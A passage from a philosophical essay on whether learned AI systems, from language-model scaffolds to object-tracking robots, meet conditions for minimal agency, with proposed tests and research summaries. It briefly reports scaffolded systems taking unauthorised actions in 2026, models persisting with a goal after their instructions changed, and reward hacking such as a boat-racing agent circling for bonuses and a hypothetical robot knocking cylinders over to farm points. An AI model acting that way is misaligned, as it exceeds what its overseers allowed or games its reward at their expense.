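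Some writers attribute properties to a whole system that its parts lack. In *Introducing a four-fold way to conceptualize artificial agency*, Van Lier (2023) discusses laboratories in which an AI system designs experiments and a robotic platform performs them. She holds that the laboratory as a whole plays a more active part in research, while the AI system inside it does not actively take part in the experiments. Chai and Railton add that an organised group can be an agent even when its members are agents too, so a model combined with memory, tools and a loop could be an agent whether or not the model instance inside it is one.

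The defender has the stronger argument. But if the assembly is the agent, its success is not evidence that the trained model is one, and only part of the assembly is a learned system.

### Purposes that come from a prompt

Gardner and Baulin report that critics deny that language-model systems are goal-directed independently of their prompts. On this view, the purpose of correcting the sales tax belongs to the user, and the coding system only carries it out. Menon and colleagues' work gives this view some support. They had models pursue profit for 15 steps, then changed the original instructions to make low emissions the goal. Models from the GPT and Gemini families switched at once. It seems odd to say that a system has a purpose of its own if anyone who can edit its instructions can replace that purpose.

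The same experiment complicates the objection, however. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept pursuing profit, so their goal did not depend only on the current prompt. But persisting with an old goal hardly made them better agents than the models that switched, and they may have failed to register the change. A model that switches reliably might also have a stable purpose of following its instructions, like a good employee whose manager changes their assignment.

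On Pettit's account, a prompt could supply a purpose just as a designer could, provided that the purpose controls behaviour in varied circumstances. The coding system meets this condition if it finds the renamed file, leaves the copy alone, tests its correction and tries again when the test fails. Having the request in its input is not enough. GPT-5.1 and the standard Gemini 2.5 Flash had the same instructions when they took over the drifting portfolio, but only GPT-5.1 reliably acted on them.

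In 2026, systems in scaffolds also took actions that nobody had authorised, and OpenAI now tests for this risk. But a system can exceed its instructions while pursuing the goal it was given.

Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil would still ask whether the system can form new goals from its own experience. That condition is reasonable for the autonomy they describe, in which an individual's actions reflect its own history, but it is too strict for minimal agency. List and Pettit's robot is a minimal agent even though its only goal is the one its designers gave it.

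## What would have to be designed in

The sceptical claim is easier to test if it is written as a specification that an engineer could try to meet. Suppose the bottle robot's table holds identical cylinders, and its job is to set one particular cylinder upright. The robot must pick out that cylinder, track it, maintain the purpose of having it upright, act when it isn't, and change its approach when an action fails. A system whose purpose concerns only a condition, like the bacterium's, would not need to pick out or track anything.

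| Requirement | Behavioural test | Internal test |
|---|---|---|
| Picking out an object | Lay two cylinders side by side so that they touch. The robot should grip one, not both or the line between them. | Alter the information about which parts of the image belong together. The grip should shift to match. |
| Tracking it | Roll the cylinder behind a screen. The robot should look where it would have rolled to. | Alter the state that records the hidden cylinder's position. The robot should search in the new place. |
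| A lasting purpose about it | Interrupt the robot for a minute and move its arm. It should return to the same cylinder. | Alter the state that marks the target. The robot should change targets without changing its estimate of where things are. |
| Correcting a mismatch | Knock the cylinder over again from a new angle. The robot should set it upright again. | Make the robot represent an upright cylinder as fallen. It should try to lift it. |
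| Updating after failure | Fix the cylinder to the table. The robot should try something else, then stop, but still lift other cylinders. | Erase the record of the failure. The robot should try again. |

The behavioural tests need situations that the robot did not meet in training, because habit could be enough to pass in familiar ones. The internal tests are all causal interventions. The test of failure also checks binding, which is whether the robot attaches what it learns to the right things. A robot that gave up on every cylinder after failing with one would have learned something, but it would not have passed this check.

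### Object categories written by hand

A programmer can meet much of this specification directly. The program defines what a cylinder looks like and creates a numbered record for each one that the camera detects. Suppose record 7 is for a cylinder 40 centimetres from the table's left edge, rolling right at 10 centimetres per second. The program predicts that it will be at 45 centimetres half a second later. If the camera then detects cylinders at 44 and 60 centimetres, the program assigns the one at 44 to record 7. If it detects none, the program can keep moving the recorded position to the right.

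Researchers can find the registration in this robot without a probe and alter it by editing a number. But the programmer has to anticipate everything that matters. A mug does not fit the program's definition of a cylinder, and a cylinder that hits something behind a screen will not be where the program calculates.

In the 2000s, the roboticists Joseph Modayil and Benjamin Kuipers built an early test of a less rigid approach, a mobile robot that learned to represent objects from its own sensing and movement. The robot mapped the fixed parts of its surroundings, grouped the sensor readings that did not fit the map, and followed each group over time. It then learned the objects' shapes and which of its own movements reliably changed them. Although the robot started without a list of objects, its designers had built in a procedure for finding and following whatever moved.

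### Object slots

An object slot is a part of a system's memory reserved for one object. Locatello, Weissenborn and colleagues (2020), in *Object-Centric Learning with Slot Attention*, introduced a widely used way to fill slots without telling the system what objects look like. It works as follows:

1. A neural network turns the picture into a list of numbers for each patch, which describes the patch and its position.
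2. The program fills each slot with random starting numbers.
3. It calculates a score for how well each patch matches each slot.
4. It turns each patch's scores into shares that add up to 1 across the slots.
5. Each slot takes an average of the patches, weighted by its shares, and a small learned network combines this average with the slot's old contents.
6. The program repeats the matching, sharing and averaging, usually for three rounds in all.

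If M(i, j) is the score for patch i and slot j, the slot's share of the patch is:

share(i, j) = e^M(i, j) / (sum of e^M(i, k) over every slot k)

The slots compete for each patch because its shares add up to 1, so one slot's share can grow only if another's shrinks. The table shows one round, with invented scores, for two identical cylinders 10 and 30 centimetres from the left edge.

| Patch | Position | Score with slot A | Score with slot B | Share for A | Share for B |
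|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left cylinder, top | 10 cm | 2 | 0 | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| Left cylinder, base | 10 cm | 1 | 0 | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| Right cylinder, top | 30 cm | 0 | 1 | 0.27 | 0.73 |
| Right cylinder, base | 30 cm | 0 | 2 | 0.12 | 0.88 |

Slot A's average position is (0.88 × 10 + 0.73 × 10 + 0.27 × 30 + 0.12 × 30) / 2, or 13.9 centimetres, and slot B's is 26.1. Slot A now matches the left cylinder better than before, so it will get a larger share of that cylinder in the next round. Position is enough to separate the cylinders even though they look the same.

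During training, another network redraws the picture from the slots, one slot at a time. The training program reduces the difference between the copy and the original, without anyone labeling the objects. Locatello and colleagues scored how well the slots matched the true objects, with 100 for a perfect match. On computer-generated scenes of solid shapes, slot attention scored 98.8, while an ordinary network that filled the slots without competition scored 60.4.

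Real images are harder for slot methods. Tian, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *ContextFusion and Bootstrap*, say that existing methods are too sensitive to low-level features and capture too little about contours and shapes. Such a method might put the two halves of a striped cylinder into different slots. *QASA* (2026) describes one remedy, DINOSAUR, which reconstructs the features computed by an already trained vision network rather than pixels. This makes slots work better on real images, but also makes them depend on what a network without slots has learned.

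The original method handles only still pictures. Because the slots start with random contents, the left cylinder might be in slot A in one frame of a video and in slot B in the next. Engineers can reduce this problem by starting each frame's slots from the contents of the previous frame's slots. *Object-Centric World Models Meet Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026) describes two extensions to video, SAVi and SAVi++, which keep slots consistent over time by predicting how parts of the image move and how far away they are. When a cylinder is hidden, no patch in the current frame matches its slot, so the system must predict the slot's contents without seeing the object. PLATO made predictions like this for each object. It was given the objects' outlines, but slots could replace them.

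### Planning with a learned model

Engineers can also have a robot learn the effects of its movements and use what it has learned to plan. In *V-JEPA 2*, Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) started with a network trained on ordinary video, kept its encoder fixed, and trained a new predictor on less than 62 hours of video of a robot arm. Given a description of the scene and a movement, the predictor learned to predict how the description would change. Its training used no rewards and no labels for the task the arm was attempting.

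The user states a goal by showing the robot a picture of the finished scene. The planner generates hundreds of possible movements, predicts the result of each, and compares it with the encoder's description of the goal:

distance = sum of |predicted number − goal number| over the whole description

Suppose the goal's description is (5, 2, 0). If moving left would lead to (5, 1, 1), the distance to the goal would be 0 + 1 + 1 = 2. If moving right would lead to (3, 2, 4), the distance would be 2 + 0 + 4 = 6, so the planner ranks left higher. It generates new candidate movements similar to the best ones, repeats this several times, and makes the best movement it has found. Then it observes again and replans.

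The researchers tested the robot in two laboratories that did not appear in its training videos. It grasped a cup in 65 per cent of trials and a box in 25 per cent. When they also gave it pictures of two intermediate stages, it moved a cup to a new place in 80 per cent of trials and a box in 65 per cent. Octo, a model trained to imitate demonstrations, succeeded in 15 and 10 per cent. Each figure comes from only 20 trials. The results also depended on the camera's position, which the researchers adjusted by hand until it worked well.

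Planning again after every movement lets the robot correct many mismatches. If the cup slips, the next plan starts from the cup's new position. However, the method keeps no record of failed actions, so a robot facing the same scene may keep making much the same plan. The robot's goal is also defined by how the whole scene looks. If somebody swapped two identical cylinders, the scene would match the goal picture equally well, so the robot would have no reason to track either one.

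In *RoboJEPA*, Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026) trained larger predictors on data from 12 types of robot. In simulation, abilities appeared in a consistent order as training computation grew: moving the arm, holding on to an object while moving, going around an obstacle, and finally pushing an object towards a target. In the pushing task, the arm started and finished in the same position, so only the object's position distinguished the goal from the start. No model succeeded at this task until training had used about 10²² arithmetic operations. Success required only that the object move towards its target, but even that requires predicting what a push will do to it. The predictors learned this without object slots.

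Larger models became reliably better at getting around the obstacle only after the researchers changed the last stage of training. They used sharper images and made the models predict ten steps ahead, instead of two, from their own predictions.

### Robots that join language, vision and action

Vision-language-action models turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. Zholus and colleagues tested two of them, π0-FAST and π0.5, on the same real robot as their own models. The table gives the percentage of successful trials.

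| Model | Form of the goal | Grasp | Lift | Pick and place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoboJEPA, 4 billion weights | Picture | 60 | 30 | 21 |
| RoboJEPA, 8 billion weights | Picture | 67 | 50 | 27 |
| π0-FAST | Text | 22 | 12 | 40 |
| π0.5 | Text | 5 | 0 | 53 |

The researchers warn against comparing the two kinds of model directly, because their goals and training differed. π0.5 never succeeded when told to lift an object, although it often picked one up and put it elsewhere, which involves lifting it. Zholus and colleagues suspect that words such as "lift" were rare in its training data. If so, it failed to connect a word with a task, and the failure is weak evidence about whether it registered the object.

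In a test with unfamiliar objects, a robot told to "pick up the gasket" might fail because it has not learned the word. It would be fairer to show the robot an object unlike anything in its training data and ask for "the one on the left". To succeed, the robot would have to single out the object without recognising what kind of object it was.

### Reward training in a body

Butlin's account would probably exclude all the robots in the table, because imitation and prediction are not the kind of learning he requires. Excluding the planning robots is awkward, because they choose each movement for what it will lead to. A robot that learned by physical trial and error, with a reward for each success, would meet his condition more clearly.

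A body also gives a robot a way to check what counts as one object. Windridge (2015), in *On the Intrinsic Limits to Representationally-Adaptive Machine-Learning*, treats what a robot sees as guesses about objects that the robot can test by touch. Two cylinders lying end to end may look like one long cylinder. If the robot pushes one end and only half of the shape moves, there are two cylinders. Salay similarly thinks that learning about individual objects takes sustained interaction with them.

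Miller (2025) argues in *An Eye for an 'I'* that agency requires the ability to sense and manipulate a world. Miller accepts that a system could be a limited agent in a limited world, such as a simple game, and thinks engineers could combine existing parts to build systems with much more agency. This supports giving AI systems robot bodies, but not the claim that every minimal agent needs a physical body.

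Reward training can still produce narrow habits. Miller cites a system that learned the video game *Breakout*, in which the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball. The system struggled when researchers moved the paddle higher up the screen, a change that people adapted to quickly. It had learned to succeed in one arrangement but hadn't learned enough about the paddle and ball to cope with another.

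Rewards can also produce a purpose that nobody intended. In another of Miller's examples, OpenAI trained a network to play a boat-racing game, and it circled endlessly to collect bonuses instead of racing. The cylinder robot could go wrong in the same way if it earned a point each time it set a cylinder upright. Setting three fallen cylinders upright would earn 3 points, but knocking one over and setting it upright again every 20 seconds would earn 30 points in ten minutes. A robot that learned to do this might register the cylinders perfectly and pursue a stable purpose that its designers didn't want. A reward for each minute that a cylinder stayed upright would remove this incentive.

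### A proposal for minimal agenthood

Dias Ferreira (2026), in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, proposes a different specification. A system is an agent only if it has all of the following, at least in part:

- standing intentions that organise its behaviour
- perception of its situation
- an appraisal of what matters at the moment
- selection of behaviour within constraints
- feedback that revises its later behaviour

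Appraisal is the most distinctive requirement. Dias Ferreira imagines an assistant that notices a critical warning from its user's workplace, messages about a school event, and an alert that the user has not moved for hours. It must decide which matters most and whether to interrupt. A thermostat is not an agent on this account because its threshold is fixed and it appraises nothing. The cylinder robot might qualify if it could judge which fallen cylinder to deal with first and learn from its failures.

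The proposal is purely theoretical, and its list does not include tracking objects. Designers would not have to write the five structures by hand, since Dias Ferreira specifies what the structures must do but not how to build them. The parts that must not be learned are two safety checks, one on what the system may perceive and one on which of its actions may affect the outside world. So engineers who followed the proposal would have to design the agent's limits, but its ability to act for a purpose could come from training.

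### Three cylinder robots

The following comparison is a thought experiment, so its predictions come from how the robots work, not from trials. Two identical cylinders lie on a table. A light shines on one for a second, and the robot must set that cylinder upright and leave the other lying down. The light gives the robot a purpose that concerns that particular cylinder.

Engineers build three robots with the same camera and arm, and enough memory for a whole trial. The rules robot uses the numbered records described above. The reward robot is a single network that turns camera images into movements, trained with rewards for setting the lit cylinder upright. The slot robot carries its slots from frame to frame, predicts how movements will change each slot, and plans with those predictions. Neither the reward robot nor the slot robot has seen a screen, a swap or glue in training.

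| Change after the light goes off | Rules robot | Reward robot | Slot robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| A screen hides the lit cylinder | Looks behind the screen, if its program keeps records of missing objects | Probably lifts the visible cylinder or stops | Looks behind the screen, if the slot keeps its contents |
| Somebody swaps the cylinders in full view | Follows the right one, unless they pass so close that the records get mixed up | Probably goes to where the light shone | Follows the right one, unless the slots exchange contents |
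| Somebody glues the lit cylinder down | Repeats its attempt, unless a rule tells it to stop | Probably repeats movements that used to work | Repeats its attempt, unless the failure changes its predictions |

If a robot looks behind the screen, it may be tracking the cylinder, or it may search behind any screen it sees. The engineers should therefore run some trials with a screen that hides nothing. A robot that tracks the cylinder will ignore the screen in those trials.

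The swap is most informative when the robot chooses consistently. A robot that guessed between the cylinders would have only about a 2 per cent chance of choosing correctly in at least 15 of 20 trials, so a score that high would be good evidence of tracking. A score of zero would suggest that the robot had instead remembered where the light shone.

The glued cylinder cannot be lifted, so failing to lift it would not count against any of the robots. The test is how they respond to the failure. A robot that tries the other end, gives up, and later lifts a different cylinder without hesitation has attributed the failure to the right object. One that repeats the same movement forever may still have a purpose, but it does not update on its failures.

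If the reward robot fails where the slot robot succeeds, that gives the sceptic some support, but the failure may come from the training data. The engineers should then train both robots on screens, swaps and glued cylinders, and test them on changes that were not in the training, such as three cylinders or a moving box. If the reward robot passed, and altering its internal record of the lit cylinder redirected its arm, that would refute the claim that designers must build in a structure for objects, at least for this task. If it still failed and the slot robot passed, that would be good evidence that the slots supplied something the training could not easily produce. If only the rules robot passed, that would show only that a machine can meet the specification, which List and Pettit never doubted.

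### Whether the structure is designed or learned

It is unclear whether the slot robot is still a bottom-up learned system, because its designers supplied the slots and training filled them. This is a difficulty for both sides. A sceptic can call the robot a hybrid and say that its success confirms the claim, because engineers had to design it specifically to register objects.

A defender can reply that every learned system has some designed structure. For example, engineers choose how many layers a transformer has and how information moves between them. If any designed structure stopped a system from counting as bottom-up, no system would count, and the sceptical claim would apply to nothing. Slots also have no object categories built in. The designers decide how many slots there are and make them compete, but training determines what ends up in them.

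The sceptic can answer by distinguishing general structure from structure made for objects. The same transformer design can process text, pictures and moves in a board game, whereas slots are designed to divide a scene into separate objects. The distinction is reasonable, but the sceptic then has to show that systems with only general structure cannot meet the specification.

Windridge argues that a learner that represents the world as coloured pixels could not spontaneously start to represent it as objects unless it already had some capacity to do so. He imagines a brain connected from birth only to a video camera, and says it would not divide the world into objects because it could not act on anything.

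If "capacity" means only that the learner must be able to form such representations, every network that learns to form them had the capacity, and the argument gives no reason to design anything in. If it means a ready-made structure for objects, the evidence is against the argument. DINOv2, trained only on still pictures and without ever acting, learned to tell two identical cars apart. Windridge could reasonably reply that grouping the parts of a picture falls short of representing an object that persists and moves. But V-JEPA 2 learned to keep a hidden ball in its predictions after further training on video, also without acting.

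Researchers chose the videos with boxes and balls from which V-JEPA 2 learned to do this. If the sceptic counts that choice as designing the ability in, then the sceptic is claiming only that systems need suitable experience, which is true of people as well.

Training alone can produce some object registration, but it may be fragile, as when the model kept predicting a coin that somebody had taken away. The sceptic would do better to argue that built-in structure might make the ability more reliable. That conclusion would be useful to engineers, but it is much weaker than the original claim, because an agent can lose track of things and still be an agent.

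Windridge suggests a compromise in which designers supply a basic level and the robot builds on it. A robot might start with the ability to detect solid things by touch. It could then discover that some of them have room for others inside, form the concept of a container, and test it by trying to put something in. Modayil and Kuipers's robot and the slot robot both fit this pattern. In such systems, object registration is partly designed and partly learned.

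The answer also doesn't settle whether the system is an agent. Newborn chicks expect hidden objects to persist without having learned this from what they have seen, yet we attribute the tracking to the chick rather than to natural selection. Likewise, if a robot keeps track of the lit cylinder and sets it upright after a swap, the robot is doing the tracking, whether an engineer or a training program gave it the means.
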